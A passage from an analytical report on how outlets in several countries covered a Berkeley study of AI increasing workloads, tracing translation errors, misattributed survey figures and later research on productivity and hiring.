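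The Chinese translation is worded more strongly in other places. Under the headline, it says that employees' workloads have increased sharply, whereas the nearest English line, a photo caption, says that workers are “increasingly taking on more tasks”. It also changes 40 interviews into interviews with 40 employees, although the researchers did not say how many people they interviewed.

The page is a translation, so it is poor evidence of how Chinese journalists saw the study. Its two outside experts are still a social worker in Brooklyn and an adviser to companies, and neither mentions China. Little can be attributed to the Chinese editors beyond the decision to run the story.

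### Reports in Russian and from Moldova

Politsturm, a left-wing Russian-language site, used the study as evidence against capitalism. Its article *Применение ИИ способствует выгоранию работников* (“The use of AI contributes to worker burnout”) appeared on 16 February 2026. It begins with a survey by Stakhanovets, a Russian company that sells software for monitoring employees. In the survey, 36% of Russian workers said they were ready to leave their jobs because of burnout and meaningless tasks, and 55% linked their dissatisfaction to toxic managers, unclear duties and excessive control. The article then presents the Berkeley study as though it explained these numbers.

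The survey doesn't explain the Berkeley findings very well. The causes it lists are things that managers do, and nothing in Politsturm's summary suggests that the survey covered AI. The staff in the Berkeley study had expanded their own jobs, with little explicit pressure from anyone. Politsturm leaves that out, and doesn't mention the size of the company or that the research was unfinished. The site links to the Russian news outlets RBC and Gazeta.ru, but its text includes the phrase “burnout machines” and a time saving of “about 3%”, so parts of TechCrunch's story evidently reached it too.

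Politsturm's political argument is more interesting than its use of the survey. It claims that under capitalism employers use every new technology to intensify work and increase profit, and that "bourgeois researchers" who recommend pauses and human contact are treating symptoms. The study offers some support for the first claim, because the company got extra work done without hiring for it. But anyone who makes that claim has to explain why people would intensify their own work when no manager required it. One possible reason, which commenters on Hacker News had already raised, is fear of looking slow beside colleagues. Politsturm doesn't tell its readers that the extra work was voluntary, so it never addresses the question.

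Four days later, the Russian business consultancy KORUS Consulting asked a similar question from the employer's side. Its *ИИ ускоряет работу, но кто за это платит* (2026), or “AI speeds up work, but who pays for it”, reports that the staff chose to use AI and often took on more by themselves. It then argues that who gains depends on how workers earn their living. Freelancers who finish faster can take more jobs or earn the same in less time, at least until they reach the limit of what they can handle. Salaried employees do denser work for the same pay, perhaps with a bonus or promotion later, so most of the benefit goes to the employer.

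The consultancy KORUS says the study's key conclusion is that AI lowers the cost of tasks but doesn't settle how to use the time saved. That is a sensible interpretation, but it is KORUS's own and not the study's conclusion. KORUS's most useful proposal is to let employees take efficiency gains as either money or time off, though Ranganathan and Ye did not examine pay. It supports the proposal with a British trial of the four-day week, after which one in six participants said no bonus would persuade them to return to five days. The trial shows that many people value time highly, but it did not test what happens when AI creates the spare time.

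Another of the consultancy's proposals could make the problem worse. KORUS wants variable pay to reflect each person's contribution and the density of their work, but it also wants companies to limit intensity. An engineer who earned more for running several AI agents at once would have a new reason to keep doing so, and the pay system would then conflict with the limits. Because KORUS advises businesses, it also has an interest in presenting the finding as a management problem that a client can fix.

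Natalya Kopylova turned the study into self-help advice for the Russian site Lifehacker in *6 причин, почему ИИ заставляет нас работать больше* (“6 reasons why AI makes us work more”). Like KORUS, she credits Yale as well as Berkeley and says the company has more than 200 staff, so the two may share a Russian-language source. Her page shows a publication time, 11:00, but no date. The headlines around it concern a bug in iOS 27 and the start of the school year, which suggests it was published around September 2026, well after the first wave of coverage.

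Kopylova says that employees stayed at work longer than they should have, a stronger claim than the researchers made, and attributes the engineers' extra checking to “team leaders”. Her most important change is to tell readers that they can follow the researchers' advice themselves without waiting for orders, though she notes that it was addressed to companies. She advises them to plan breaks, group similar tasks and talk to people. This is practical for someone whose employer will do nothing, but Ranganathan and Ye specifically warned against relying on employees to regulate themselves. If colleagues' speed sets expectations, one person who takes more breaks may fall behind.

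In Moldova, Logos Press took its report from a publication it calls The Insider, probably the Russian-language investigative site of that name. Eduard Lisovoi's (Лисовой) article, *AI doesn't reduce the workload of human employees*, described all three forms of intensification and every step of the cycle, which none of the retellings of TechCrunch's article did. It also covered the norms for an "AI practice" in reasonable detail, but didn't mention that the research was in progress or that nobody had to use the tools.

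The English page gives the second researcher's name as “Maggie Sinzi”. The standard Russian spelling of Xingqi is Синци, and a translator working back into English could easily render that as Sinzi, mistake it for a surname and drop Ye. Ranganathan, an associate professor, becomes an assistant professor, possibly also because of translation, since the Russian academic rank of *dotsent* has no exact English equivalent. The final paragraph says that “it found” a rise in AI use among US employees from 40% to 45%, without saying who “it” was. These errors are typical of a text that has been translated twice, but Lisovoi conveyed the substance of the study better than several writers who got the names right.

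### Who asked for the extra work

Madhyamam Online's *AI use at work may increase burnout and lower quality* was one of two other reports that changed the study's account of why people did more. It was on the Indian newspaper's English site by 10 February. Its headline and first sentence are cautious, but it later says that AI “led to higher expectations from employers”, that fewer workers completed tasks that had once needed more staff, and that those workers then received more responsibilities.

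Ranganathan and Ye did not report a smaller workforce. The closest their article comes is observing that employees absorbed work that might have justified extra help or a new hire. The company may therefore have had fewer people than it would have had without AI, but that doesn't mean it had fewer than before. A reader of the Indian report would probably picture a firm that had cut staff and given their work to the remaining employees. That does happen elsewhere, and on the same day Tech Brew had made a similar argument about US job cuts.

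The claim about employers' expectations has some basis. The sentence that ITMania translated in full mentions rising organizational expectations for speed and responsiveness, and Ye told Counts that extra effort can turn into “standard performance”. However, the researchers attributed the rise mainly to colleagues' example, whereas in Madhyamam Online's account employers ask for more and workers comply. The account also says that people who do not code were “now expected to use AI tools”, although the company had left the choice to them.

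The same report also cites a blog post by Siddhant Khare, an AI engineer, who argues that people learn less when they turn to AI before struggling with a problem. This may well be true, but the Berkeley study was about workload, not skill. The report introduces his point with “Some users also said”, which makes him sound like one of the people the researchers interviewed.

In Israel, Ynetnews placed the study in a wider international context than any other report covered here. Its article *More tasks, same hours*, online by 12 February, referred to the single American firm in the study as “technology companies” and said workers reported “being required” to write prompts, check facts and manage AI agents. It said companies in China had combined AI with close digital monitoring and the “996” schedule of twelve-hour days, six days a week. It also discussed European privacy and labour rules,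 and said Israeli programmers now have to supervise whole systems of automated tools. Ynetnews named no sources for this international survey except reports by the International Monetary Fund.

The headline also conflicts with other coverage. Ynetnews says AI packs more tasks into the same working day, while heise and OMR say employees extended their working hours. The researchers published no totals for working hours, so no figures support either version. At the end, Ynetnews credits *Harvard Business Review* with the statement, “The problem is not the technology, but the management.” None of the other reports discussed here includes this line, which fits poorly with a study in which workers' own enthusiasm caused much of the harm.

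### Route, country and type of outlet

The table includes the foreign reports whose route and treatment of the caveats can be compared.

| Report | Text it drew on | Research in progress? | Company | Source of the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heise online | Magazine article | Yes | About 200 staff | Often voluntary |
| ForkLog | Magazine article, apparently | No | About 200 | Staff's own initiative |
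| Fortune China | *Fortune* | Yes | 200 | Voluntary |
| ITMania | TechCrunch | No | About twenty | No pressure on staff |
| The Mainstream | TechCrunch | No | 200 | Nobody asked for it |
| DigitalToday | TechCrunch | No | About 200 | Grew “naturally” |
| dev.ua | TechCrunch | No | 200 | Not stated |
| Lisovoi | The Insider | No | About 200 | Not stated |
| Politsturm | Russian news sites, apparently | No | Not stated | Not stated |
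| KORUS Consulting | Unclear | No | More than 200 | Often staff's own initiative |
| Madhyamam Online | Unclear | No | 200 | Assigned to staff |
| Ynetnews | Unclear | No | Several companies | Required of staff |

Fortune China kept the caveat that the research was unfinished and ForkLog lost it, even though Fortune China was one step further from the magazine article. Distance from the original therefore does not explain the pattern by itself. A translator has to include every sentence, but someone writing a summary can easily treat “in progress” as padding and cut it. Translators also have to repeat the source's mistakes, which is how *Fortune*'s claim about corporate America reached Chinese readers. Reports included the size of the company much more often than the state of the research, perhaps because a number looks like a fact that a news story should have.

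An outlet's country explains very little about how it covered the study. The two German outlets handled the evidence differently, and so did the two Indian ones. Both Indian outlets led with burnout, but they disagreed about whether anyone had asked for the extra work. The Russian-language texts range from a revolutionary argument to advice on taking breaks. There are also too few reports from any one country to support a claim about its press.

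The source a writer copied seems to have influenced the opening of an article more than the type of outlet did. The sites that retold TechCrunch in South Korea, Ukraine and India all put burnout in their headline or opening sentence, as TechCrunch had, while heise, ForkLog and Lisovoi began with the increase in work. The type of outlet had more influence on the closing recommendations. KORUS recommended changes to pay, Lifehacker recommended habits, and Politsturm recommended ending private ownership of the means of production. They were all writing for readers who expected roughly that kind of conclusion, so the study itself probably had little influence on what they recommended.

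These comparisons rest on a small and uneven selection. Several searches found no Bulgarian or Norwegian report, but such reports may well exist, because the search index favours English pages. For the same reason, the pages found from heise, DigitalToday, dev.ua and Logos Press are all in English, and their German, Korean, Ukrainian, Russian or Romanian readers may have seen a text with fewer or different mistakes.

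## Reports that read the study as good news about productivity

A smaller group of writers took the study as evidence that AI makes people productive or, in one case, that it leaves their jobs safe. Nearly all of them acknowledged the strain on workers, but most treated the extra output as an established fact and burnout as its consequence.

Some of what Ranganathan and Ye wrote supports this reading. In the text that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted, they refer to an early “productivity surge” and to the “empowering cognitive boost” that many workers got from the tools. They imagine a manager asking, “Isn’t this the productivity explosion we’ve been promised?” They answer with a warning about hidden strain but don't reject the idea outright. They also report no layoffs, so a reader could easily suppose that everyone at the company kept their job.

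The optimistic reading is that AI raised output at the company, and that AI is helping workers who produce more, not replacing them. Establishing the first claim would require measuring output. The second also depends on how much output the company can use or sell.

### An enthusiast, a consultant and a headline about jobs

Stark (2026) wrote *Harvard Says AI Makes You Work More, Not Less. Can Confirm* as an enthusiast. On 10 February he described still working past midnight with several AI agents and Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. He said he was there “Not because I have to be. Because I can be.” After seven months of working this way, he took the study to mean that AI expands people's ambition rather than saving them time.

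"Ambition" is a good word for what drives task expansion, and it makes the extra work sound like an opportunity. The claim about time is less accurate. Ranganathan and Ye write that AI accelerated certain tasks, so it presumably saved time on those, and people then filled that time with something else. The picture with Stark's article shows a coding program as a slot machine, which is close to the gambling comparison fhd2 made on Hacker News. Stark writes for a site that carries his own name, so he probably keeps much of what his late nights produce. A salaried designer at the company in the Berkeley study would be in the other position KORUS Consulting described, doing denser work for the same pay.

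Disaster Avoidance Experts, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, saw nothing remarkable in the results. In *Generative AI Is Reshaping Work Exactly As Expected*, its writer objects to the researchers' “posture” of surprise and argues that task expansion follows from the basic mechanics of automation, because when a machine takes over part of a job, the remaining tasks are divided differently and new ones appear. The writer claims to have seen this at every company they have helped.

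The objection is partly fair, since Tech Brew made a similar point with steam engines and self-checkouts. But Ranganathan and Ye mostly predicted that company leaders would be surprised, and an effect can be predictable and still wear people out. The theory also leaves the question of jobs open, because automation removes some tasks and creates others, and which effect is larger varies from case to case. The consultant's experience comes from companies that wanted help adopting AI, which are likely to have many keen users.

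The marketing trade site ContentGrip went furthest on employment. Its headline, *AI isn’t killing jobs, it’s overloading them*, turns a study of working habits at one company into a claim about jobs in general. The article is gloomy about productivity, and its subheading describes rising burnout among early adopters, so the good news is only in the first half of the headline. The study doesn't support that half, because Ranganathan and Ye did not report how many people the company employed before and after employees started using AI.

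The headline also presents overload and job losses as alternatives, but job cuts can overload the staff who remain, as Tech Brew had argued.

### Whether anyone measured the gains

The writers who mentioned productivity disagreed about how much it had risen. According to heise online, it had “increased significantly”. *Fortune* used the word “skyrocketing”, while Tom's Hardware's *Using AI actually increases burnout despite productivity improvements, study shows* credits AI only with the potential to “marginally improve productivity”. The study contains no figure that could settle the disagreement. TechCrunch took the study as confirmation that AI is useful to workers, a safer claim because it doesn't specify the size of the gain.

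Economists usually define productivity as output divided by labour, often counted in hours. Hours matter here because the staff had also spread their work into lunch breaks, evenings and early mornings. Someone who gets 10% more done by working 10% longer has produced more in the week but no more per hour. Without records of both output and hours, a reader can't tell that person from one who became more efficient.

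The engineers' reviewing makes any productivity gain even harder to calculate. Suppose a designer spends two hours using AI to make a feature that an engineer would have written in three. If an engineer then needs two hours to correct it, the company has spent four hours on a three-hour job, though the designer may still feel unusually productive. The corrections could just as easily take half an hour, which would save the company half an hour overall. Interviews with the designer alone would sound much the same in both cases.

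Workers used AI to revive tasks they had long put off. Some of these were probably valuable jobs that nobody had had time for, and others had presumably waited because they did not matter much, so a count of finished tasks would not measure how much the extra output was worth.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, later published figures on its own staff's output, of a kind the Berkeley article lacks. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as its use of AI agents spread. They also followed the same employees over time and found that these employees' output rose as they took up new AI tools. This is better evidence than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, because the keen users may have been more productive to begin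 with. But something else may have changed in the same months, and more code does not necessarily mean a better product.

The same research also supports the Berkeley researchers' worry about supervision. By August, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents and monitoring what they did, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". So output per person can rise while people also have much more to check. Anthropic is an extreme case, since its staff build AI for a living, and it has an obvious commercial interest in the result. But Ranganathan and Ye described a similar combination at the much smaller firm they studied.

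### From higher output to safer jobs

Even if AI made staff at the company in the Berkeley study more productive, that wouldn't mean their jobs were safe. Ranganathan and Ye do not mention layoffs, so their article is not evidence that there were none.

The researchers' remark that staff absorbed work that might have justified “additional help or headcount” suggests the opposite. Employees also attempted work that they would once have outsourced. If a freelance programmer used to do that work, the freelancer has lost a customer, though the company still has the same employees.

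Higher productivity alone doesn't determine how many workers a company needs. Suppose ten workers each produce 1 unit of work a day, or 1.2 units with AI. The number of workers the company needs is the output it wants divided by the output per worker, so it also depends on how much output the company wants.

| Units wanted per day | Workers needed without AI | Workers needed with AI |
|---|---|---|
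| 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 13 | 13 | 10.8 |

If customers want no more than before, the company could manage with eight full-time workers and a part-timer. If they want 12 units, all ten workers keep their jobs, and if they want 13, the company needs most of an eleventh person. Each worker produces 20% more in all three cases, so the number of jobs depends on whether demand grows by less than 20%, exactly 20% or more.

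The last row is easy to misread because a company in that position hires one person and could truthfully announce that it had adopted AI and was still growing. With the same demand but no AI, it would have hired three. Whether AI created one job or prevented two depends on whether the customers would have bought the product anyway, and AI may have made it cheap enough for them to buy. If wages were the company's only cost and it passed the whole saving on to customers, each unit would cost about 17% less, and sales would have to rise by 20% to keep all ten workers busy. A lower price raises sales that much in some markets but has little effect in others.

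Extra checking would change these numbers. If one of the ten workers spends the whole day correcting the others' AI-assisted work, the remaining nine produce 10.8 units, or 1.08 for each of the ten. Ten units would then take about 9.3 workers instead of 8.3. The reviewing that burdened the engineers in the Berkeley study may therefore have protected a job or two, though inefficiently.

Ranganathan and Ye did not study demand for what the company sold, though they showed that work can grow without that demand, because employees found new tasks for themselves and revived old ones. An employer may be happy to have people already on the payroll do those tasks, but might not keep paying ten people if nobody bought the results.

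### Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026, draws on 66 interviews that the economists Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory conducted at 58 companies using Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described cutting a job that someone held. Most of the reductions came from firms that expected to grow without hiring staff they would otherwise have needed, which corresponds to the middle row of the illustration. About a third came from leaving posts empty after people resigned, which is closer to the top row, except that the company waits for people to leave. Ten companies had hired more because of AI, mainly to get the tools into use, and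 some of those jobs may disappear once that is done.

In one of Neely's examples, which closely resembles task expansion, a company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Product managers and designers at the company in the Berkeley study took on programming in the same way. A journalist who visited either firm could have written a cheerful story about people learning new skills. Another company dismissed nobody, but it cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it started using an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules.

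Contractors seem to have fared worse than employees. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (roughly, "Anthropic reveals a surreal record of AI shaking up the workplace"), a long account of the research on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), reports that nine companies had reduced outsourcing in areas including software development, customer service and legal work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet — It's Just Slowing Hiring*, adds that offshore contractors were particularly affected, and that the researchers saw this as a possible early warning for countries that sell business services abroad. A count of layoffs at American companies would miss most of these contractors.

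Some findings from the interviews also support the optimists. Companies mostly wanted more output from their existing staff, according to Faisal, and about half of the uses that raised output improved products and services or created new ones. The other half sped up or extended existing work. New products can bring in new customers, so a company might reach the bottom row of the table and need more people. One start-up told Anthropic that it would need four times as many employees without AI. This does not necessarily mean that AI eliminated three-quarters of its jobs, because a young company might never have been able to afford that many employees.

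Very little of the benefit went to employees as free time. Huxiu reports that among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest. These figures fit the Berkeley engineer's remark that people don't end up working less. They may understate the time people saved, though, because some workers kept quiet about it. One executive discovered that employees were hiding the time they saved, ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend it walking their dogs. The staff in the Berkeley study had mostly filled such time with more work, so AI evidently doesn't affect everyone the same way.

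Anthropic asked its own customers about tools it sells, so the sample excludes companies that never bought Claude and probably most of those that tried it and gave up. Faisal notes that the researchers chose companies for their range and did not claim that they represented the economy, and Neely calls the result "a signal rather than a census". It is hard to judge which way any bias runs. Anthropic has an interest in hearing that AI causes few layoffs. Reduced hiring is bad news for people looking for work, but a finance director may see it as a reason to buy Claude.

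The companies' explanations also deserve some caution, because a manager who hired fewer people than planned can't know how many they would have hired without AI, and crediting a new technology is more flattering than blaming weak sales. Neely cites Stanford research that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI lagging behind that of their peers, mostly because of weaker hiring. The researchers left open how much of the gap AI had caused.

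If AI is the cause, an absence of layoffs is least reassuring for the youngest workers. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as agents took on more work, though at a growing company the share can shrink while the number of junior hires rises. Neely warns that companies that stop recruiting beginners will later run short of experienced staff, because people learn judgement by doing the work. A law firm in Anthropic's interviews had started to address this problem by having junior lawyers review AI drafts of some legal documents alongside senior colleagues.

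## Errors in the coverage and how they spread

Several later pages about the Berkeley study give a burnout rate for each rank of employee: 62% for associates, 61% for entry-level staff and 38% for top executives. Ranganathan and Ye published no burnout rates. The figures come from a survey by DHR Global, an executive recruitment and leadership consulting firm. A story on Decrypt, a cryptocurrency and technology news site, probably led writers to connect them with the Berkeley study.

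### Survey figures credited to the wrong study

DHR Global's *Workforce Trends Report 2026* (2025) came out on 18 November 2025, nearly twelve weeks before the *Harvard Business Review* article and while Ranganathan and Ye were still doing their fieldwork. The firm surveyed 1,500 office workers aged 21 or older who were proficient in English. A third were in the United States and Canada, a third in Germany and Britain, and a third in India, Hong Kong and Singapore. Overall, 83% felt at least some burnout, almost the same as the 82% a year earlier.

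The figures for each rank measure how burnout affected engagement, not how common burnout was. DHR asked respondents whether burnout decreased their engagement with their work, increased it or made no difference, and 62% of associates, 61% of entry-level employees and 38% of top executives said it decreased their engagement. A burned-out executive who still felt engaged would not be in the 38%. Oddly, 26% of all respondents said burnout increased their engagement, so some may not have understood the question as DHR intended. DHR Global published no burnout rate by rank, but its report makes these figures easy to mistake for one, because it introduces them by saying that burnout “hits some employee groups harder than others”.

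The survey also provides little evidence that AI caused the burnout. Respondents most often blamed overwhelming workloads (48%) and long hours (40%), followed by trouble balancing work with family life, lack of recognition and boredom. AI is not on the published list. It may well have added to some of the workloads, but in answer to a separate question, 55% of respondents said generative AI tools made them more engaged and only 13% said the tools made them less engaged.

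Decrypt's story covered both the Berkeley study and the DHR survey, which it correctly presented as a separate study of 1,500 professionals, 83% of whom had some burnout. But at the end, just after quoting the Berkeley researchers, it said that “the data” showed burnout among 62% of associates, 61% of entry-level staff and 38% of top executives. Readers would naturally have taken the data to be Berkeley's. In the same sentence, Decrypt also reduced DHR's measure to plain burnout, so the figures were already wrong before anyone else credited them to Berkeley.

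IndustryWeek's *DHR Global*, whose readers mostly work in manufacturing, gave a more careful summary in only a few more words. It reported that entry-level employees and associates had the highest levels of “reduced engagement due to burnout”. DHR used much the same wording when it returned to the figures in *The Burnout Problem Leaders Can’t Ignore*.

The best evidence of copying is in TianPan.co's *UC Berkeley Study*, a post about AI and burnout. Its sentence about the DHR survey matches Decrypt's almost word for word, so the writer must have copied either Decrypt or a page that had copied it. The post correctly credits the 83% to DHR, but it presents the other three figures as burnout that the Berkeley researchers recorded “by month six of the study”. The headline changes the meaning again, to 62% who “Report Unsustainable Workloads”.

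*AI Was Supposed to Save You Time. It's Burning You Out Instead*, an article on the AI-training site FindSkill, credits the same three figures to TechCrunch. An earlier paragraph names DHR and reports that 52% of its survey respondents said burnout dragged down their engagement. The 62%, 61% and 38% are the same result broken down by rank. The writer evidently didn't notice the connection, which suggests that the figures came from someone else's summary rather than from DHR's report.

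Two other pages also changed what the 83% refers to. *Berkeley Study Finds AI Increases Employee Workload Instead of Reducing It*, a short blog post by ypyl dated 9 March 2026, says that 83% of employees reported a heavier workload because of AI, and cites only *Harvard Business Review*. The Interview Guys' *AI Burnout Is Real*, on a career-advice site, makes the same claim about "workers in the study". The error may have come from the sentence that TianPan.co shares with Decrypt, which mentions the 83% and then overwhelming workloads. Two people are unlikely to have made the same change independently, so one probably copied the other, or both used a third page. There is no proof of either, and nothing on the two pages shows that their writers had read Decrypt.

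| Figure | What DHR's respondents reported | What later writers claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | At least some burnout | AI increased their workload (ypyl, The Interview Guys) |
| 62% | Associates: burnout reduces engagement | Burnout among associates (TianPan.co, The Interview Guys) or “mid-level” staff (ypyl) |
| 61% | Entry-level staff: burnout reduces engagement | Burnout among entry-level staff (all three) |
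| 38% | Top executives: burnout reduces engagement | Burnout among top executives (TianPan.co, The Interview Guys) or “managers” (ypyl) |

The blog ypyl added another error by changing the names of the ranks. It gives 38% for managers, but DHR's figure for managers is 48%, so even a reader who knew the numbers came from DHR would be misinformed.

Some arithmetic would have raised doubts about the 38%. For 38% of the top executives at the company in the Berkeley study to be burned out, the company would need at least eight top executives, because no share of a smaller group rounds to 38%. That would be a lot for a firm of about 200 people. Ranganathan and Ye also did not compare staff by rank.

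Some readers believed the numbers and drew conclusions from them. In the replies on TianPan.co, an engineering manager called the gap between 62% and 38% "the most damning number in this study". Another person made the good objection that a growing company might have changed people's roles with or without AI. This is close to the study's real weakness, the lack of a comparison group. But the same person said they were not dismissing the burnout data and called DHR's 83% alarming, although DHR had found almost the same rate a year earlier.

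The Interview Guys explained the gap by arguing that executives decide how a company adopts AI while junior staff clean up what the AI produces, and they advised job seekers to treat the difference as “a long-term career consideration”. They supported this with a genuine quotation from Ranganathan and Ye about fatigue and burnout, which made the borrowed figures look like part of the same finding. The theory may be right, but the DHR survey had better evidence for it than the figures they used. In that survey, 74% of top executives said generative AI made them more engaged, but only 27% of entry-level employees did.

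### Two hundred employees and a Harvard magazine

The confusion between the size of the company and the size of the sample began on the first day. Willison (2026) described the research on 9 February as a “study of 200 employees”, though he called the findings initial. Small and Kobie wrote much the same a day or so later. Madhyamam Online referred to “observations of 200 employees”, and the blogger Moth put the number in a headline, *A Study Watched 200 Workers Use AI for Eight Months*. A writer shortening “a study at a company with about 200 employees” could easily arrive at Willison's phrase independently, so there is no reason to think they all copied him. Information Age avoided the error by saying that the researchers observed work habits at a company of around 200.

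The phrase isn't entirely wrong, since Ranganathan and Ye may have seen something of most people's work through their office visits and the company's chat channels. But what they know about how people felt comes largely from the 40 or so interviews. Percentages from a survey of 200 workers, randomly sampled from a large workforce, would usually be accurate to within about 7 points. With 40 workers the margin would be more than 15 points, and the article doesn't say that the interviewees were a random sample.

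The error probably also made the false burnout rates easier to believe. Readers would expect a figure such as 62% from a survey of 200 people, but not from a study based on observation and interviews. Moth, for example, described the fieldwork accurately, including the interviews, but under a headline that sounds like a report of an experiment.

Calling the work a “Harvard study” is a simpler mistake. *Harvard Business Review* belongs to Harvard University, but it publishes articles by people from many other institutions. Tom's Hardware used the phrase and never mentioned Berkeley or named either researcher. The Interview Guys used the heading “The Harvard Study That Changed the Conversation” above a paragraph that correctly credits Berkeley, and Stark had put Harvard in his title on 10 February. The name could make a short article about unfinished research sound more authoritative than it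 was, though it doesn't change any finding.

### Warnings reported as results

Some writers reported what Ranganathan and Ye feared might happen as though it had happened. On 10 February, *Fortune* said that AI “could” be burning workers out. On 10 March, in a story about other research, *Fortune* (2026) described the study again without that caution, saying that the heavier workload “subsequently led to more burnout” and that AI reduced efficiency “in the long run”.

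The magazine's first claim is partly excusable, because the researchers also described burnout without a "can" in one sentence, but they wrote nothing similar to excuse the second. Eight months is a short time to observe a long-run effect, and Ranganathan and Ye never measured efficiency.

*Fortune*'s second version was a short background passage in an article about something else. Writers usually summarize such background in a sentence or two, and they can easily drop a qualifier like “can lead to.” This may be why the later story is less accurate than the earlier one, which was about the study and had room for the details.

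*AI adoption leaves workers exhausted as a new study reveals rising workloads*, published by the digital policy site Digital Watch, said that adopting AI was “creating burnout rather than improving productivity”. This went further than Small's earlier claim in *Entrepreneur* that burnout cancelled out the gains. Workers at the company told the researchers that they felt more productive, and the researchers did not say they were wrong.

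In Tom's Hardware, under the heading “The gains are real”, Jon Martindale called the study “quite unambiguous” in finding that AI helped employees do more. His opening paragraph said that the extra pressure resulted in “more unforced errors and more frequent employee burnout”. But the researchers published no counts of errors or burnout from before or after the staff started using AI, so their findings don't show that either became more frequent. Engineers did have to fix mistakes in their colleagues' AI-assisted code, but programmers also made mistakes before AI.

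Further down, Martindale wrote that errors “may mount” and experienced workers “may leave”, which is close to the original. The article therefore presented the same risk as both a result and a possibility. He also wrote that people who felt they were getting a lot more done were “more often getting a little more done”, but the study did not measure the gap between how productive people felt and how productive they were.

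When Martindale suggested that people might use AI rather as they use social media, for the satisfaction of a quick response, he told readers that the study “doesn't take this speculative leap”. He added no such disclaimer to his claims about errors and burnout.

He also said that the study's hypothesis, that AI work leads to more work, “proved accurate”. But Ye had told Counts that the project began without a fixed hypothesis.

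Rich (2026), writing for the software company Freshworks, made the opposite mistake in *Change is good, right?*, claiming that the Berkeley researchers “expected to find relief” and found exhaustion instead. Martindale had said they correctly predicted more work. The two researchers actually observed an office without a firm prediction. Each writer may have supplied one because it made a better story.

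### Details with no known source

Moth wrote that "by month six" the study had found a spike in reports of burnout, anxiety and decision paralysis. FindSkill used almost the same sentence, and TianPan.co has a version with cognitive fatigue in place of burnout. Ranganathan and Ye's article contains no similar statement. The study began in April, so its sixth month would be about September 2025, and identifying a spike in that month would require monthly counts of reports, which the article does not include.

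The mention of decision paralysis may be a careless exaggeration of Ranganathan and Ye's warning about weakened decision-making. The date is harder to explain. It does not appear to be a mistranslation or a misread number, and all three pages correctly give the study's length as eight months.

The three pages are clearly related. Moth and FindSkill's writer list the symptoms in the same order and then cite the same survey of software developers. One may have copied the other, or both may have used an earlier page. Moth's text also appeared on the blog mothasa on 27 February, so the claim was circulating within three weeks of the original article. FindSkill's and TianPan.co's pages are undated, so it is impossible to tell who wrote the sentence first.

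Moth also presented the spike as something “the study found”. FindSkill had mentioned it after a quotation from an employee, without giving a source. Anyone checking Moth's version would therefore turn to an article that does not contain the claim.

The attribution to Yale appeared in more outlets but is just as hard to explain. Decrypt linked the research to Yale University, and so did KORUS Consulting in Russia on 20 February and Lifehacker's Russian site several months later. Ranganathan and Ye are both at Haas, and ITPro attributed the work to two Haas researchers and did not mention Yale. One of them may have a past connection with Yale that a writer came across, but that would not make the research a Yale study.

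Kopylova, who wrote the Lifehacker article, credits the research to "experts" from *Harvard Business Review* and colleagues from Berkeley and Yale. The magazine published the findings but did not take part in the research. ForkLog, which has a Russian edition, had also credited the magazine's experts, though it did not mention Yale. Kopylova or an earlier Russian writer may therefore have combined two accounts, one derived from Decrypt and the other from ForkLog or a similar source.

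That route is likely but not certain. Decrypt published first, and naming Yale is an unusual enough mistake that Russian writers probably did not make it independently. But Kopylova does not mention Decrypt, and both her version and KORUS's refer to "more than 200" employees, which suggests there was a Russian text in between.

The FindSkill article also attributes to Decrypt a long quotation about the brain needing easier tasks as a “palate cleanser” between difficult decisions, but Decrypt's article on the study does not contain it. The writer may have mixed up two sources. Language models often invent quotations and produce oddly exact details, so one may have helped write this article or the page behind the month-six claim, though none of the writers says so.

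Other mistakes seem not to have spread. The Romanian site's figure of twenty employees and the Moldovan site's “Maggie Sinzi” do not reappear in any of the later reports covered here. Writers looking for a striking fact are more likely to repeat a burnout rate or a sudden spike than a wrong surname. Language probably mattered too, since far more people could copy a mistake from an English page than from a Romanian one.

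The writers who made these errors don't appear to have corrected them. The pages by Tom's Hardware, ypyl, Moth, TianPan.co and FindSkill carry no corrections. A copy of The Interview Guys' article saved in November 2026, a year after DHR published its survey, still credited all four of DHR's figures to the Berkeley study.

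## Other research the press joined to the study, to November 2026

The Berkeley study covered one company of 200 people, and its finding looks much stronger beside a randomized trial, a national survey and the computer records of 164,000 workers. Reporters began adding such evidence in the first week, and by November 2026 some were citing the study mainly to support other people's figures. Few of the additions measured workload, though, and the results of those that came closest disagreed.

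### Older studies cited in February

TechCrunch set the Berkeley finding beside two results from 2025. In one, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026), the research organization that ran the trial, puts the likely range at 2% to 39%. Sixteen developers listed 246 jobs on open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Because the same people did similar work with and without the tools in the same months, the trial is far better than the Berkeley fieldwork at showing cause.

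The trial measured time per task, though, not how much work people had. Ranganathan and Ye described staff who got through some tasks faster and then took on more. Developers whom AI slows down may also end up busier, but for a different reason, so the trial doesn't confirm the study. It is more useful as a warning about how badly people can misjudge their own speed. ContentGrip noted in its story on the Berkeley research that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. The staff in the Berkeley study also felt more productive, but nobody timed them.

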